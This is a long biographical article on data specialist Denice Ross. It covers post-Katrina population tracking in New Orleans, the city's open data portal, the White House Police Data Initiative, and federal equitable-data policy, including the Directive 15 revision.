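# Denice Ross: public data work from New Orleans to the White House and after

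## New Orleans: community data, Hurricane Katrina and City Hall, 2001–2014

Denice W. Ross specialises in public data and has worked for a New Orleans nonprofit, the city's government, and the Obama and Biden White Houses. Since 2025 she has been Director of Federal Data Policy at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington. She has a biology degree from the University of Arizona and moved to New Orleans in 2001. The earlier dates below come mainly from *Denice Ross*, a speaker biography published by Data for Black Lives, and from her 2014 profile at the Presidential Innovation Fellows, a programme that brings outside technologists into the federal government.

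| Years | Organisation | Post |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2010 | Greater New Orleans Community Data Center | Co-director |
| 2010–2014 | City of New Orleans | Director of applications (in 2011), later director of enterprise information |
| 2014–2016 | Obama White House | Presidential Innovation Fellow (from 2014) |
| Between 2016 and 2021 | New America; Beeck Center, Georgetown University | Research and fellowship posts |
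| From November 2021 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | US Chief Data Scientist (to May 2023); also Deputy US Chief Technology Officer |
| Since 2025 | Federation of American Scientists | Director of Federal Data Policy |

### Census figures and the people who use them

Open data are government data that anyone can download and reuse, which depends on the format as much as on permission. If a city's website shows building permits only one address at a time, residents can see the records but can't download the whole file to count the permits in a neighbourhood.

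Ross spent her first nine years in New Orleans at a data intermediary, an organisation that turns public data into a form that local people and officials can use. It belonged to a network of such groups run by the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation. Ross told Stephen Goldsmith in a 2026 interview, Data-Smart City Solutions' *Federal Data, Local Impact*, that 30 or 40 cities now take part, and that members met once or twice a year to compare methods.

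They rely mainly on census data. The ten-year census is a full count, so it gives figures for very small areas, but it is out of date for most of the decade. The Census Bureau also runs the American Community Survey continuously, using a sample of households. One year's sample from a single neighbourhood is too small to be reliable, and small numbers can expose individuals, so the neighbourhood figures are five-year averages. These averages show sudden changes late and smooth them out.

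The survey was also new in 2005, when the Census Bureau began collecting it every year, according to *Disaster-induced migration and local labor markets*. Most households in that first year described the months before August. The bureau could not calculate a five-year average until it had collected the answers for 2009.

### The Greater New Orleans Community Data Center

Ross made her name at the organisation now called the Data Center, which she joined in 2001, four years after it began. It started in 1997 with a research grant to Tulane University from Baptist Community Ministries, a local foundation. According to the Data Center's own history, the project moved to United Way in 1999. Charlotte Cunliffe signed the Data Center's announcement of its new name as "Founding Director". Ross's biographies say that she co-directed the organisation from 2001 to 2010, but a 2008 press release calls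 her "Deputy Co-director", so the biographies may combine several posts.

Ross came to publish the 2000 census. Until then, according to the Beeck Center's *From Hurricane Katrina to COVID-19, Denice Ross works to 'democratize the data'*, the New Orleans figures were in spiral-bound books on library shelves. The new website, preserved as the Data Center's *Pre-Katrina Data Center Web Site*, had a page for each neighbourhood with data on homeownership, poverty and occupations. Residents of the Lower Ninth Ward and of B.W. Cooper, a public housing development, added their own explanations of the numbers for their areas. According to the Data Center, the site drew nearly five times the traffic of similar sites for larger markets. Many community leaders were harder to win over. Decisions in the city had long been based on relationships and anecdote, and the staff spent long hours in meetings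 with people who doubted that it needed data at all.

On 29 August 2005, Hurricane Katrina struck, the federal levees failed and water covered 80 per cent of the city. The neighbourhood pages now described places whose residents had left, and Ross says the data became "instantly historical".

### What residents needed to know

Six months after the flood, Ross went to City Hall to get the electricity restored to her house. In an essay for New America, *The Most Empowering Tool for Hurricane Recovery* (2017), she describes the seventh floor as so full that some people had to wait in the ground-floor lobby. An elderly woman ahead of her reached the counter without any paperwork and asked whether her neighbours had taken out permits to rebuild, because she could not decide what to do until she knew. This is one person's memory, written down eleven years later, but the woman's problem is easy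 to recognise. Few people want to live in the only occupied house on a street, so each family was waiting to see what the others did.

The city let people look up its permit records only one address at a time, so anyone who wanted to know how many houses in a flooded neighbourhood had permits to rebuild above flood level more or less had to drive down every street and look. Harvard University got special permission to use the permit file, and its team helped Broadmoor, a badly flooded neighbourhood, identify blocks that seemed close to a tipping point. Ross reports that by 2017 Broadmoor had recovered to 90 per cent of its pre-storm addresses, but she makes no comparison that would separate the value of the permit data from that of Harvard's help.

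Other neighbourhoods collected their own data, and Ross noticed a problem that she was still describing twenty years later. A well-off neighbourhood could get Salesforce, a commercial customer database, send people out with notepads to record the state of each property, and use the records to lobby City Hall. A poorer neighbourhood could not pay for the software or spare the people. This gap in data added to the demographic and economic gaps that existed before the flood. Ross gives no figures for this, but if officials act on the best-documented complaints, the better-documented streets will get more of their attention, even if no one intends it.

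### Counting households by their mail

Letter carriers, on the other hand, visited rich and poor streets alike. The Data Center's method for tracking the return of residents used their records, and the arithmetic is short:

1. Take the number of households receiving mail before the storm. In July 2005 the Postal Service counted 198,232 in New Orleans.
2. Take the same count for a later month. An address is active if someone has picked up mail there within the previous 90 days, as the Data Center's *Monthly population indicators by ZIP and parish for the New Orleans metro* (2014) explains.
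3. Divide the later count by the earlier one. The result is the number of occupied homes as a share of the old number.
4. To get from homes to people, multiply the number of households by the average household size, then add the residents of dormitories, nursing homes, prisons and barracks.

Allison Plyer of the Data Center, with Joy Bonaguro, made the case for these records in a May 2007 research note. Ross sent the note to other data intermediaries, and the blog Community Indicators (2007) reprinted her message. She signed the message Denice Warren, as she did some of her posts from that year. According to the first figures, the city had 49.5 per cent of its pre-storm households in August 2006 and 61.9 per cent in March 2007.

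By May 2007 the share was 65.2 per cent, or about 129,000 households. For the same month a local firm, GCR & Associates, estimated the population at 58 per cent of its pre-storm level, using an index of activity, such as utility use and building permits, on each of the city's 10,000 blocks. Claims Journal, which reported both estimates, gives a pre-storm population of just under 455,000. On that base, 65.2 per cent is about 297,000 people and 58 per cent is about 264,000. A planner who read the household share as a population share would have provided for about 33,000 people too many, if GCR was right.

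Both percentages can be correct if the average household shrank. Before the storm there were about 2.3 residents for every active address. If that fell to just over 2.0, 65.2 per cent of the households would hold 58 per cent of the people. Claims Journal gave the extreme example of 50,000 single construction workers replacing 50,000 families with two or three children. The number of addresses receiving mail would stay the same, but the number of people living at them would fall by more than half.

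*Using administrative data to estimate population displacement and resettlement* (Plyer, Bonaguro and Hodges, 2009) cites an analysis of the 2006 American Community Survey which found that households with children were significantly less likely to have returned. The paper also shows that the postal method fails for the months soon after the storm. For January 2006, it gives New Orleans 452,049 residents, nearly its full population, while an estimate based on public school enrolment gives 40,782. This is probably because the Postal Service was not delivering door to door and so had not updated its old counts. The Data Center therefore started its published series at August 2006, a year after the storm, so the method could not help in the months when people knew least.

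For July 2006, the postal method gave a population of 235,961. The Census Bureau's estimate was 223,388, and a household survey by the Louisiana Public Health Institute gave a range of 182,316 to 219,014. The postal figure was the highest, as one would expect if households had shrunk. No version of the method could distinguish returning families from newcomers, a serious gap for anyone who wanted to know whether the recovery was fair.

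### From ZIP codes to city blocks

The 2007 percentages came from the Postal Service's delivery statistics, which go no finer than the ZIP code, too coarse for a neighbourhood association. Finer data came from Valassis, a company that mails coupon circulars and has a commercial reason to know which houses are empty. Valassis received weekly updates from the Postal Service for individual addresses. It had also kept its list from before the storm, whereas the Postal Service does not archive its delivery statistics.

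In August 2008 the company announced that it was giving the old list to the Data Center, in a release that World of Print carried as *Valassis Data Aids in Rebuilding New Orleans Neighborhoods* (2008). Staff assigned the addresses to census blocks of roughly 25 to 40 homes and put the counts on a Google map, where anyone could compare the number of active households on a block with the number before the storm. A 2014 profile of Ross credits her as co-designer of the map. She and James Fee of RSP Architects presented it in *Postal Data & ArcView Shine Light on New Orleans Recovery*. They argued that neighbourhood groups could get on with rebuilding if they no longer had to gather the data themselves.

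The Valassis release names two users of the map but gives no figures. Holy Cross, in the Lower Ninth Ward, could cut back its house-by-house surveys. Kingsley House, a local nonprofit, used the map to find the repopulated parts of Central City when it was enrolling children in health insurance. These are the company's own examples, but they fit the problem Ross had described, since the map covered poor and rich neighbourhoods to the same standard, at no cost to residents.

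Other cities took up the idea after the housing crisis of 2008. Ross recalls that data intermediaries in places such as Youngstown and Detroit, where houses were empty for different reasons, used the same junk-mail data. They combined this data with a little-known file from the federal housing department on addresses where the Postal Service could not deliver, a rough sign of blight. The Data Center was still using postal counts in 2018, when *Neighborhood Change Rates* reported an increase of only 124 households in the whole city over a year.

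### The New Orleans Index

The percentages reached officials and reporters through a regular set of recovery statistics that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had started in December 2005 as *The Katrina Index*. The Greater New Orleans Community Data Center joined the project in January 2007, and that August the partners renamed it *The New Orleans Index*. Amy Liu of Brookings and Plyer wrote the summaries. *The New Orleans Index* (Liu and Plyer, 2007) put the city at 70 per cent of its pre-storm households in September of that year. *The New Orleans Index* (Brookings and the Data Center, 2009) gave 76.4 per cent. It also found that the metropolitan area had gained 12,400 active homes since August 2008 while school enrolment had grown by only 3,800 pupils over the year, and concluded that recent arrivals were probably single people and childless couples. Ross contributed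 to the Index but was not its author, and the acknowledgements thank her and two colleagues for research, data compilation, analysis and design.

Schigoda (2016) examined the Index's influence in a doctoral dissertation, using focus groups, a survey and interviews with people involved in the recovery. High percentages of the leaders who had used the Index said it helped them understand what was happening, set priorities and make the case for new investment. Their answers are good evidence that leaders used the Index but weak evidence that it had an effect, because these leaders had already chosen to use it and Schigoda was a former colleague of Plyer and Ross. The Data Center says its wider work included giving City Hall evidence, in the first census after Katrina, that the population was larger than official figures had shown. By its own estimate, this prevented a possible loss of $61 million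 in federal funds.

### Inside City Hall

The city's own records were still closed. In 2009 Ross, as a private citizen, asked the city to release its permit data. Officials told her they would have to pay their software supplier tens of thousands of dollars to add a download button to the public website. This is known as vendor lock-in, where a supplier makes it hard for a client to extract its own data, and therefore hard to leave. The map of land parcels was just as difficult to get. It shows who owns each piece of land, and planners can overlay flood zones, permits and code violations on it. Neighbourhood groups shared bootleg copies, by e-mail according to Risk and Resilience Hub. When the Federal Emergency Management Agency asked Ross for the parcel data, she had to refer its staff to the bootleg version.

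Ross joined the city government in 2010 and released the parcel map as one of her first acts. She writes that grateful residents hugged her at public meetings. In 2026, she said City Hall had been her favourite job.

The larger project was data.nola.gov, the city's open data portal. Its launch date is uncertain. *A Brief History of Open Data in New Orleans* (Soenksen, 2016), by a city employee, puts it in early 2011. But E Pluribus Unum's *New Orleans launches open government data site* places it on the same day as the release of the sixth New Orleans Index, which dates from August 2011. August is probably right, because that report was written on the night Ross announced a "soft launch" on Twitter. The first datasets covered parcels, streets, building permits, council districts, census figures and hurricane damage assessments. The city later added data on emergency demolitions, then a calendar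 of code enforcement hearings. It also released the locations of hospitals, nursing homes and evacuation pick-up points.

After the storm, Ross and her husband left three or four entries in the city's permit records under their address, most of them false starts. A clerk looking for the right permit could ignore the others, but an analyst counting permits to decide where money should go would have greatly overestimated the amount of rebuilding.

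The best-known use of the portal was BlightStatus, an app that a team from the nonprofit Code for America built with the city in 2012 to show how far each derelict property had moved through code enforcement. Ross tells of a crowded meeting at which a resident complained about the collapsing house next door and held up a printout from the app listing every inspection and its findings. The director of code enforcement opened the same page on his tablet, and so did council staff. Nobody disputed the facts, and the discussion went straight to what to do. Ross places this meeting "five years after the storm", which would be 2010, but the app dates from 2012, so the meeting took place at least seven years after the storm.

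Yaukey and Knaggs, in *Evaluating Blight Reduction in New Orleans, 2010-2014*, estimate that the city had between 15,000 and 20,000 fewer blighted addresses by early 2015 than in September 2010, a fall of 35 to 46 per cent. Over those years the city was also inspecting and demolishing buildings, and owners were making repairs, so it is unknown how much of the fall, if any, came from publishing the records on the portal.

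In a 2015 White House blog post, reported in FedScoop's *10 years later*, Ross wrote that open data in New Orleans had "finally reached escape velocity" and was on an unstoppable path. Soenksen's history, from a year later, is more sober. It describes the city as an early leader that still had no established policy on what to publish, and whose departments could not easily find out what data the others held. The mayor issued a data policy in August 2016, according to the City of New Orleans' *Why Open Data?*. Ross had left for Washington two years earlier and was by then working on the release of police records.

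## Police data and the fellowships, 2014–2021

Ross moved to Washington in 2014 to join the third round of Presidential Innovation Fellows. The programme paired people from companies, nonprofits and universities with federal officials for "tours of duty" of six to twelve months, according to an archived White House page. It began in August 2012, and Federal News Network reports that 61 people took part in the first two rounds.

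For part of her fellowship, she worked with the Department of Energy on gathering private companies' data for use in disasters, when businesses often hold information that people need. According to the White House's *"Lantern Live" Mobile App Lights Way for Citizens Impacted by Disasters*, drivers had few tools after Hurricane Sandy in 2012 for finding petrol stations with both fuel and the power to pump it. The department responded with an app that let people report on their local stations. Ross's biographies do not list the app among her projects or give any results for her work with the department.

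A larger scheme, the Outage Data Initiative Nationwide, collects standardised data on power cuts from electricity companies. ExecutiveGov reports that by the time Ross was promoting it as US Chief Data Scientist, it had taken eight years to build and included more than 60 utilities in 26 states. It must therefore have begun around the time of her fellowship, but her biographies do not credit her with starting it.

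### Police records after Ferguson

In August 2014 a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, who was 18. Federal officials wanted to know how police violence affected Black communities, but police departments did not release data on their use of force, according to FedScoop's *U.S. chief data scientist explains government's push for greater use of disaggregated data*, a 2022 interview with Ross. The public radio station WCBE reported that even the government's national count of people killed by police was badly wrong. Police forces had published crime statistics for over a century, but Wood (2018) points out in *The Paradox of Police Data* that these describe what the public does, while data on officers' actions are much harder to find.

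In December 2014, President Obama set up an 11-member Task Force on 21st Century Policing. In her 2015 slides, *The White House Police Data Initiative*, Ross counted 14 task force recommendations that dealt with data, technology and transparency. The Benton Institute's *Using Technology and Data to Improve Community Policing* reports that leaders from 16 cities and counties met at the White House to compare what they had already tried. On 18 May 2015, Obama announced the Police Data Initiative in Camden, New Jersey. Ross led it for the White House with Clarence Wardell, according to a podcast by GovEx, a centre for government data at Johns Hopkins University.

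A department that joined promised to publish at least three datasets on its dealings with the public. The White House's *Building on the President's Call to Action to Leverage Open Data* specifies that the data had to be disaggregated, incident-level and machine-readable. In practice this means a file with one row for each traffic stop or use of force, which anyone can sort and count. A PDF with the year's total does not qualify, nor does a map without the underlying records.

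Each department chose which three datasets to release. Ross's slides list arrests, stops, shootings by officers, assaults on officers and community meetings attended as options, so a department could keep its promise without publishing anything on use of force. FedScoop says the first 14 departments almost always included it, though. The slides also include Code for America's advice on getting started, such as removing any attributes that are "major sticking points". This would get a file published sooner, but the disputed fields may be the ones an outside analyst most needs.

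The slides also set out a theory of change in which regular publication would "inherently help to build and sustain trust" and residents and programmers would use the data to build tools for holding the police to account.

In a second part of the initiative, twelve police departments agreed to share records with researchers, according to the White House's *Launching the Police Data Initiative*. The aim was to improve the early warning systems that pick out officers who may need training or other help. There had been little or no research on which warning signs mattered. The University of Chicago started with the Charlotte-Mecklenburg police in North Carolina, and the White House (2015) reported a goal of cutting false positives by 25 per cent.

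### How many departments took part

FedScoop reports Ross's figures as 14 departments at the start and 129 jurisdictions by the end of the Obama administration. *Growing Number of Communities are Using Data to Improve Policing*, the government's announcement by Davis, Austin and Patil, also gives 129. But the White House named 21 jurisdictions at the launch. Route Fifty's *One year later* (2016) explains that 14 had committed in April 2015, a month before Obama's speech, and others joined before he gave it. Later counts come from the White House and from the Open Government Partnership's *Build Safer Communities with Police Open Data*, an independent review of whether the United States had kept its promises on transparency.

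| Date | Departments or jurisdictions | Datasets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2015 | 14 | not given | Route Fifty |
| May 2015 | 21 | 101 promised | White House |
| July 2015 | 24 | not given | Ross |
| October 2015 | 26 | 40 released | White House |
| April 2016 | 53 | more than 90 released | Route Fifty |
| June 2016 | 57 | 136 released | Open Government Partnership |
| Later in 2016 | 129 | more than 170 released | Davis and colleagues |
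| September 2017 | 135 | 295 released | Open Government Partnership |

The departments that signed up published fewer datasets than they had agreed to. At three datasets each, 129 departments should have released at least 387, but they had released a little over 170. Many had only just joined, but a year later the total was still only 295, against a minimum of 405. Some departments published far more than three (Los Angeles County had nine on shootings alone), so many others must have published fewer than three.

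Several of the 129 departments policed large cities, so together they served 44 million people, about one American in seven. But they made up less than one per cent of the country's roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies.

### What became of the data

The Open Government Partnership's reviewers rated the initiative's effect on access to information "major" and its effect on public participation "marginal". They called the release of so much police data in one place unprecedented, and singled out the files on use of force and shootings by officers. The events for the public were promising but one-off.

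The reviewers' main worry was data quality. Some departments count drawing a gun as a use of force and others do not, so a city's high figure may only reflect a broad definition. Officers raised the same problem at a White House meeting in April 2016, and some said that threatening language might count, according to the Sunlight Foundation's *Lessons learned from a year of opening police data* (2016). The foundation was a partner in the initiative, so it had no reason to exaggerate the difficulty. *Open/Opaque* (Robinson-Sweet, 2022) found that the use-of-force files still varied widely in what they recorded.

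Privacy was harder to settle because the same details that made the files useful could endanger victims. An abuser can use an address in an incident report to find a victim. The Sunlight Foundation cites a National Domestic Violence Hotline survey in which 60 per cent of the women who had not dealt with the police after an incident said they had stayed away because they wanted privacy. Departments could blur each location to the nearest hundred-block, but many small ones lacked the skills to do this.

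Jim Burch, president of the National Police Foundation, which hosted the initiative, gave the fullest account of its decline. He spoke to Ganim (2023) in *Who are body cameras really for?*, a podcast from the Brechner Center for Freedom of Information at the University of Florida. Camden, where Obama had announced the initiative, never posted a dataset. Other departments offered a PDF with five years of arrest totals and found more detailed data too hard to extract. Most American police departments have fewer than 25 officers, and many have no computer staff of their own.

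One officer asked Burch why he would ever want to give people data that they would not understand and might manipulate. The argument that worked best on such people was about saving work rather than building trust. If the file was already online, the department could point to it when someone made a public records request, instead of repeatedly copying the same list.

Even departments that published their data were often disappointed. Some told Burch that they had cleaned the data and built a website, but that nobody had downloaded anything after three or four months. He thought the initiative had never taught departments how to interest residents in the files.

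The Justice Department's community policing office took over the initiative in late 2016. Federal funding continued into the first Trump administration, until officials asked Burch to redirect it. He blames this less on politics than on the lack of progress. By 2023 the initiative's website had so many broken links and outdated files that he wondered whether it was doing more harm than good, and he described the initiative as "on life support". The site was still online in 2026.

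The practice of publishing police data outlasted the federal programme. In March 2024, a separate project, OpenPoliceData's *Datasets* (2024), gave access to 437 datasets from 158 departments and 10 whole states. It is unknown how many of these departments would have published their data without the programme.

### Ross's verdict

Ross told FedScoop in 2022 that the initiative had changed what police and citizens expected, "but we didn't create a mechanism for turning that data into action". She called open data "necessary and not sufficient".

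In Ross's New Orleans work, the director of code enforcement was in the room when the resident held up the BlightStatus printout, and it was his job to deal with the house. There was no such meeting for police stop data. If the data showed that officers in one district searched Black drivers far more often, nobody had a duty to explain the figure or act on it.

Dallas is the best case against her verdict. Its police chief, David Brown, published 12 years of data on shootings by officers. Government Technology's *White House Police Data Initiative Doubles Police Data Programs in First Year* (2016) reports that, at the 2016 meeting, he credited the city's transparency efforts with a 67 per cent fall in complaints of excessive force and a 45 per cent fall in deadly force incidents in 2015. These are large falls, but they are a chief's figures for his own department over a single year, with no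 comparison city, so they don't show how much of the change came from publishing the data.

The verdict also fits the public half of the initiative better than the internal half. An early warning system does have a mechanism, since a supervisor receives the warning and can send the officer for training. But the 25 per cent improvement in Charlotte was only a target.

Many departments never published the data they had promised, and others published files that could not be compared, so Ross was too kind when she spoke as if the data were there and only the action was missing. In a 2023 Bureau of Justice Statistics webinar, *Equity and Law Enforcement Data Collection, Use, and Transparency*, she said that a later federal working group differed from the initiative because 18 agencies and offices had each identified what they could do themselves.

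### One set of records for the city, another for the FBI

While Ross was working on the initiative, a police chief told her that he had one set of data for understanding what was happening in his city and another, which was only extra work, that he sent to the federal government. She told the story in her 2026 interview with Data-Smart City Solutions to argue that local and federal records should have the same structure. A chief who uses the figures himself also has a reason to correct them.

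Her example of this is the non-fatal shooting. Whether a bullet kills someone depends partly on luck and on how close the hospital is, so a city that studies only gun deaths misses most of its gun violence. In some cities, non-fatal shootings are three to four times as common as fatal ones, according to the National Case Closed Project's *Tracking Nonfatal Shootings and Other Violent Gun Crimes*, a guide for police. Yet the FBI's national standard had no way to record that a victim had a gunshot wound. Officers had to use a code such as "other major injury", which could also describe someone beaten with the butt of a gun.

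Ross says that some cities added the question to their own forms, that the FBI adopted it "in the last six months", and that the next task is to spread it to 18,000 agencies. The FBI's *UCR Program Quarterly* (2025) describes a much slower process. The FBI's advisory board recommended a "gunshot wound" code in June 2021, and the director approved it that August. It reached the manuals in June 2025, and states have until 2029 to adopt it. The bulletin gives consistency with the FBI's other collections as the reason and does not mention local forms, so it neither confirms nor rules out Ross's account of where the idea began.

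Even then the count will have gaps, because many agencies do not report to the newer crime system. About 76 per cent of agencies reported to it at the end of 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Support for Law Enforcement Agencies' Transition*, but only 48 per cent did in the five most populous states. The next local proposal may have to wait longer, because in June 2025 the advisory board backed a pause on new proposals until spring 2030 to give the FBI and local agencies time to catch up with changes already approved.

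### Between government posts

After her fellowship, Ross became a senior adviser at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office. Her biography at New America, a Washington think tank, refers only to "the Obama White House", not OMB, and says she used data to make community-based federal programmes more effective and sustainable.

She then joined New America, where she was data strategy lead for its Phase Zero Project. According to her later fellow's profile at Georgetown University's Beeck Center, she also studied climate security and how networks of people can make progress on large problems. In November 2017, after a severe hurricane season, she took part in a Police Data Initiative webinar on open data for disaster recovery, which the initiative's *PDI Blog* advertised under the title "Extreme Times Call for Extreme Data".

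At the Beeck Center, Ross supported data collaboratives, projects in which organisations pool data on a shared problem such as opioid addiction or disasters. Her main subject was the 2020 census, the first that most households could answer online, which began just as COVID-19 spread. According to the Beeck Center, she concluded that the Census Bureau had kept the count going largely through local partners whom residents already trusted. Her conclusion does not cover how accurate the count was.

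She also led the creation of USapportionment.org, a website for members of Congress, their staff and reporters. After each census, the government divides the seats in the House of Representatives among the states by population. The site covers the history of that process and of the size of the House, and was meant to help users understand the new figures when they came out.

Ross was a senior fellow at the National Conference on Citizenship, a nonprofit, where she led work on digital preparations for the census. She also worked on Pandemic to Prosperity, a regular series of data to help communities recover from COVID-19. The work was much like that on the New Orleans Index, and Allison Plyer, her former colleague at the Data Center, led the series.

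## Disaggregated data at the White House, 2021–2025

Ross returned to the White House in November 2021 as US Chief Data Scientist. DJ Patil, whom Obama appointed in 2015, was the only person to have held the post before her. Trump left it empty throughout his first term, according to FedScoop's *White House appoints Denice Ross as US chief data scientist*. In May 2023 Ross became Deputy US Chief Technology Officer for tech capacity, as Burgan reported for the trade publication MeriTalk, and her deputy, Dominique Duval-Diop, took over as Chief Data Scientist on 16 May. The exact date Ross left the second post is unclear, but the Biden administration ended on 20 January 2025 and she joined FAS the same year.

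### What the posts could and could not do

Both posts were in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president and coordinates agencies. As Chief Data Scientist, Ross's job was to set out a vision for federal data, promote good practice and help agencies recruit data specialists. She could not order an agency to collect or publish anything. Under a 2018 law, each agency has its own chief data officer, and OMB sets the statistical standards that all agencies must follow. Her second post covered technology as well as data, but her role was still to advise and coordinate.

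Her influence therefore depended on attaching data to work that agencies already had to do. She told FedScoop in 2022 that she wanted to build data into the president's priorities "so data isn't a side thing". One of these priorities was the $1.2 trillion infrastructure law. Her small team helped to publish a structured list of the law's funding programmes, so that data intermediaries, like the one she had worked for in New Orleans, could point smaller communities to the money. The biggest obstacle she named was that staff in different agencies now met mostly online but had mostly incompatible collaboration software.

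### Averages and small groups

Disaggregated data are data broken down by group or place. An invented example shows why this matters. A benefit programme has 10,000 eligible people, who belong to two groups:

| | Eligible | Enrolled | Share enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 9,000 | 7,650 | 85% |
| Group B | 1,000 | 350 | 35% |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 8,000 | 80% |

A manager who sees only the bottom row has little reason to worry, even though nearly two-thirds of Group B get nothing. The breakdown shows the manager where to look but doesn't explain the gap. The forms may be in the wrong language, or the office may be too far away.

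In practice the manager often has only the bottom row. Agencies have not usually asked applicants for personal details that don't affect their eligibility, according to the Equitable Data Working Group's *A Vision for Equitable Data*, a 2022 federal report. The manager could survey the eligible people instead, but a random sample of 400 would include only about 40 from Group B. The margin of error would be about 4 percentage points overall and about 15 for Group B, whose true rate could be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent. To halve Group B's margin, the manager would need four times as many people from the group, or about 1,600 interviews in all if the sample was still random. The original sample might include only four disabled people from Group B, so one person's answer would move their result by 25 points.

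The working group accepted that larger samples were not a cost-effective way to study the smallest groups. It suggested combining several years of answers instead. The American Community Survey does this for its neighbourhood figures, and in both cases the results are less current.

Small numbers also threaten privacy. If a table for one town shows that all four disabled members of Group B receive a benefit, anyone who knows one of them can learn that this person receives it. The National Science and Technology Council's *Progress on Implementation of the Recommendations of the Equitable Data Working Group* (2023) gives the example of Black transgender people in a rural community who apply for federal aid. Agencies can remove identifying details, check tables before release, or let approved researchers use the records only under controlled conditions. These measures reduce the risk, but limiting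 access to approved researchers also keeps the detailed data from the local groups Ross most wanted to reach.

Another way to protect people's privacy is noise infusion, which adds small random changes to the published figures. In 2026 the Commerce Department restricted the Census Bureau's use of it. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warned that the bureau might publish less data on race and ethnicity as a result. Without noise infusion, the bureau may have to withhold small numbers or merge small groups with larger ones.

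### From executive order to subcommittee

On his first day in office, 20 January 2021, President Biden signed Executive Order 13985, on racial equity and support for underserved communities. It set up the Equitable Data Working Group to find out what data the government lacked. The order gave the Chief Data Scientist a place in the group, but the post was vacant, so Alondra Nelson of OSTP represented it. She chaired the group with Margo Schwab of OMB. Ross had been Chief Data Scientist for five months when the group reported in April 2022, but she is not listed as a member.

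The group defined equitable data as data that allow a rigorous assessment of whether government programmes treat everyone fairly. It made five recommendations:

1. Make disaggregated data the norm while protecting privacy.
2. Make more use of data that the government already holds.
3. Give agencies the staff and skills to assess whether their programmes are fair.
4. Work with state and local governments and a wider range of researchers.
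5. Give the public tools to follow the government's progress.

The second recommendation addressed the missing rows in the manager's table. In one of the group's case studies, the Treasury agreed to share its records of pandemic relief payments with the Census Bureau. The bureau could match them with its own data to estimate which groups had received the money, without the Treasury asking anyone's race.

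Ross's job was to help put the recommendations into practice. In August 2022 the White House created a Subcommittee on Equitable Data with members from more than 20 agencies and departments. She co-chaired it with officials from OMB and the departments of Education and Labor. Within five weeks the subcommittee issued two requests for public comment, one on data about LGBTQI+ people and one on how federal agencies could work with local governments, researchers and community groups. The second drew nearly 170 responses. Ross told FedScoop that the requests were serious because the subcommittee needed "the wisdom from the field" and some communities were already better than the federal government at disaggregating data.

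The subcommittee also planned a trial for the first half of 2023 in which members of the public would suggest improvements to particular datasets, and officials would say publicly whether they could make them and, if not, why. Officials would then have had a duty to respond, which Ross thought the Police Data Initiative had lacked.

Ross also returned to police data. In May 2022 Biden signed an order on policing that called for a working group on criminal justice statistics, and Ross spent part of that year helping to set up the group. By March 2023 it had more than 20 members from 13 agencies. It was to assess how police forces collect, use and publish data, and report to the president. It could recommend that forces publish their records, but each force still decided whether to do so, as in 2015.

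### What agencies changed

The subcommittee's March 2023 progress report lists dozens of changes, most of them to data rather than services. In December 2021, the Small Business Administration published figures on federal contracts by the business owner's race and ethnicity for the first time. The Education Department included enough American Indian and Alaska Native pupils in a new long-term study to follow them from ninth grade into college and work, which no earlier study had done. The Bureau of Justice Statistics enlarged its survey of crime victims so that approved researchers could produce estimates for each of the 22 largest states.

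The closest thing to a measured effect on a service comes from the Department of Agriculture. Only 4 per cent of the money in its pandemic aid programme had gone to farmers from what it calls socially disadvantaged groups, mainly racial and ethnic minorities. The department reopened applications as part of a wider effort to reach people the first round had missed, and applications from these groups rose by about 21 per cent. Ross wanted officials to find gaps and act on them in this way. But the figure covers applications, not payments, and the National Science and Technology Council gives no figure for other farmers, who could also apply again. Ross's team cannot take credit for the effort, which the department announced in March 2021, eight months before she took office.

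Ross called agencies a "mixed bag" in 2022, and the subcommittee described its first two years of progress as "foundational". The new data might eventually have led to better services, but the policy behind them ended less than two years later.

### The revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 13985 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, along with the policing order that had created the criminal justice statistics group. He argued in his order that diversity, equity and inclusion policies had replaced merit and equality with a system of preferences. In a second order that day, he called the programmes that grew out of Biden's order illegal discrimination and a waste of public money. Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Slowrolls Census Effort To Accurately Count Non-White Americans* reports that the administration also revoked equity orders dating back decades and removed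 race and ethnicity from a public database on federal employees.

The subcommittee's work on gender identity was among the first to be halted. The subcommittee had published a research plan on LGBTQI+ people in January 2023, and the Census Bureau was studying how to add questions to its household surveys. By February 2025 the bureau had stopped its work on gender identity to comply with another of Trump's orders, its former director confirmed in NPR's *Census Bureau stopped work on data for protecting trans rights* (2025).

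The administration's stated reasons are about how government treats people, not whether it should collect data about them. Someone who opposes racial preferences might still want figures by race, if only to check that an agency has stopped using such preferences. Other opponents of equity policy object to collecting the figures at all, and they have mainly opposed a standard that Ross did not write.

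### Directive 15

Statistical Policy Directive 15 is OMB's standard for how federal agencies ask about race and ethnicity. The version in force when Ross arrived dated from 1997. It classified Hispanic origin as an ethnicity, separate from race, and people of Middle Eastern or North African descent as white. Many people in both groups found that none of the listed races fit them, so they ticked "some other race". Ross advised agencies never to add that box to their own forms because it makes the data "really unusable".

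Karin Orvis, the Chief Statistician at OMB, began the revision in June 2022. That July her office also reminded agencies that they could already collect finer categories, such as Chinese or Filipino, as long as these added up to one of the standard groups. The final version came out in March 2024. It has a single question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", with boxes for "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African". Agencies must also collect more detailed groups unless they get an exemption, which OMB (2024) allows where the benefit would not justify the extra burden on the public and the agency or the extra risk to privacy.

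Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) states that Ross "oversaw" the revision. In the same article, Ross says that she "closely watched" it from "the political side" and that she and her colleagues were clear about not crossing the line. Her description fits FedScoop's 2022 account that Orvis oversaw it. Ross had good reason to insist on the distinction, because she was arguing that the new standard came from a sound statistical process and would "survive any review".

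OMB has postponed the deadlines twice since September 2025. The law firm Ogletree Deakins gives the dates for the first extension, and OMB (2026) gives the dates for the second.

| Requirement | Original deadline | After September 2025 | After March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies submit action plans | 28 September 2025 | 28 March 2026 | 28 March 2027 |
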